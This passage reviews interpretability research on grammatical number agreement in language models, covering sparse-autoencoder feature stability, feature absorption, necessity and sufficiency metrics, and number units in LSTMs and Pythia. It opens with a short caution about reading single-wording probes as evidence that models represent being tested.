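The choice of wording changed the apparent effect of model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the score rose with size for 21 of the 36 wordings and fell for the other 15. The choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A direction derived from a single wording is therefore weak evidence that models represent being tested, though Noël's preprint doesn't show that they lack such a representation.

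The features that a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found close counterparts in a second training run for only some of them. The features that recur may be the more abstract ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that recurring features more often represent how words function in context, while the others tend to respond to punctuation and parts of words.

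An activation of zero can also mislead. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but fails to activate on arbitrary exceptions, which activate another feature instead. For example, a "plural noun" feature might be zero for "children" because a separate feature responds to that word. Testing each feature on its own would miss this, and someone reading the hidden state might wrongly conclude that the noun was singular.

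### Number agreement in newer models

Recent studies of transformers test generalisation and use more thoroughly, although their units don't carry a state from step to step as an LSTM's do. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured how much a model's choice of verb depends on a group of units. Let $G$ be the average logarithm of the probability of the original sentence's correct verb form divided by that of the other form. They compare $G$ for the original sentence ($G^b$) with $G$ for the same sentence with the subject's number changed ($G^s$):

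$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^b - G^{\text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^b - G^{\text{swap}}}{G^b - G^s}$$

$G^{\text{avg}}$ is the gap after the units' values are replaced with their means, and $G^{\text{swap}}$ is the gap after they are replaced with the values from the sentence with the other grammatical number. If $G^b$ is 3 and $G^s$ is −3, a $G^{\text{avg}}$ of 0.6 gives a necessity of 80%, and a $G^{\text{swap}}$ of −1.5 gives a sufficiency of 75%.

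Yao and colleagues applied these measures to Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter language model. It learned agreement in the first 2% of its training, when many units were involved. By the end, 18 units and one attention head (a component that moves information between words) carried most of the agreement signal. Yao and colleagues found these units using sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", then showed that they also worked in sentences with relative clauses and sentences from Wikipedia. This is stronger evidence for the third step than a test with new nouns in the same template would be.

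*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selects units by magnitude, comparing each unit with itself across sentences. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, it selects the 1% of units whose absolute activations rise most from ungrammatical to grammatical sentences. Selections made separately on two halves of the sentences shared 63% to 95% of their units, compared with about 1% when the grammatical labels were random.

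Units selected for one kind of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with those selected for other kinds, such as agreement between "these" and "books". The overlap with units selected for phenomena unrelated to agreement was only 6% to 8%. Part of the mechanism therefore seems to serve agreement in general, but most selected units aren't shared between kinds.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to separate features that could all be labelled "plural". In the small model Pythia-70m, they found different features for plural nouns, plural main subjects and producing a plural verb. Removing such features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the opposite effect. The corresponding singular features were less effective, which suggests that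 the model marks plurals and treats unmarked nouns as singular. If so, a low value for a plural feature can indicate a singular subject. More features also activated on plural nouns than affected the verb, so some features that reliably indicate a plural noun have no role in agreement.

### How abstract the number units are

There is fairly strong evidence that the LSTM's number units are abstract. They respond to the subject's number whichever noun the subject is, and they keep that number when the next noun has a different one. Removing them damages agreement for one number and leaves it largely intact for the other. Similar units appeared in networks trained from different random starts or on another language, and other units carried gender. Tracking a single word, position or sequence length would not explain all of these results.

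The evidence also fits a narrower description, that the units store which verb form to produce later. Lakretz and colleagues tested the English units only on verbs, mostly with templates that used 20 nouns and 15 verbs. A unit that prepares the network to produce a verb ending in "s" would pass the same tests as one that represents a singular subject. A sentence such as "The boy near the cars hurt himself" could distinguish the two, because the verb doesn't show number but the pronoun does. If removing unit 988 made "themselves" more likely, that would support the broader description, that the unit represents a singular subject.

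In nested sentences, the units can carry one subject's number across other words, but the network can't reliably store a second number over a long distance or keep the first from affecting the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that LSTM gates encourage networks to store number in a few units because each gate acts on a single unit. But Pythia-1b has no such gates and still uses few units for agreement, so gates can't be the only reason for the sparse storage.

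The label "the number of the main subject, held until its verb" fits the results better than the broader label "grammatical number". It is still abstract because it depends on sentence structure.
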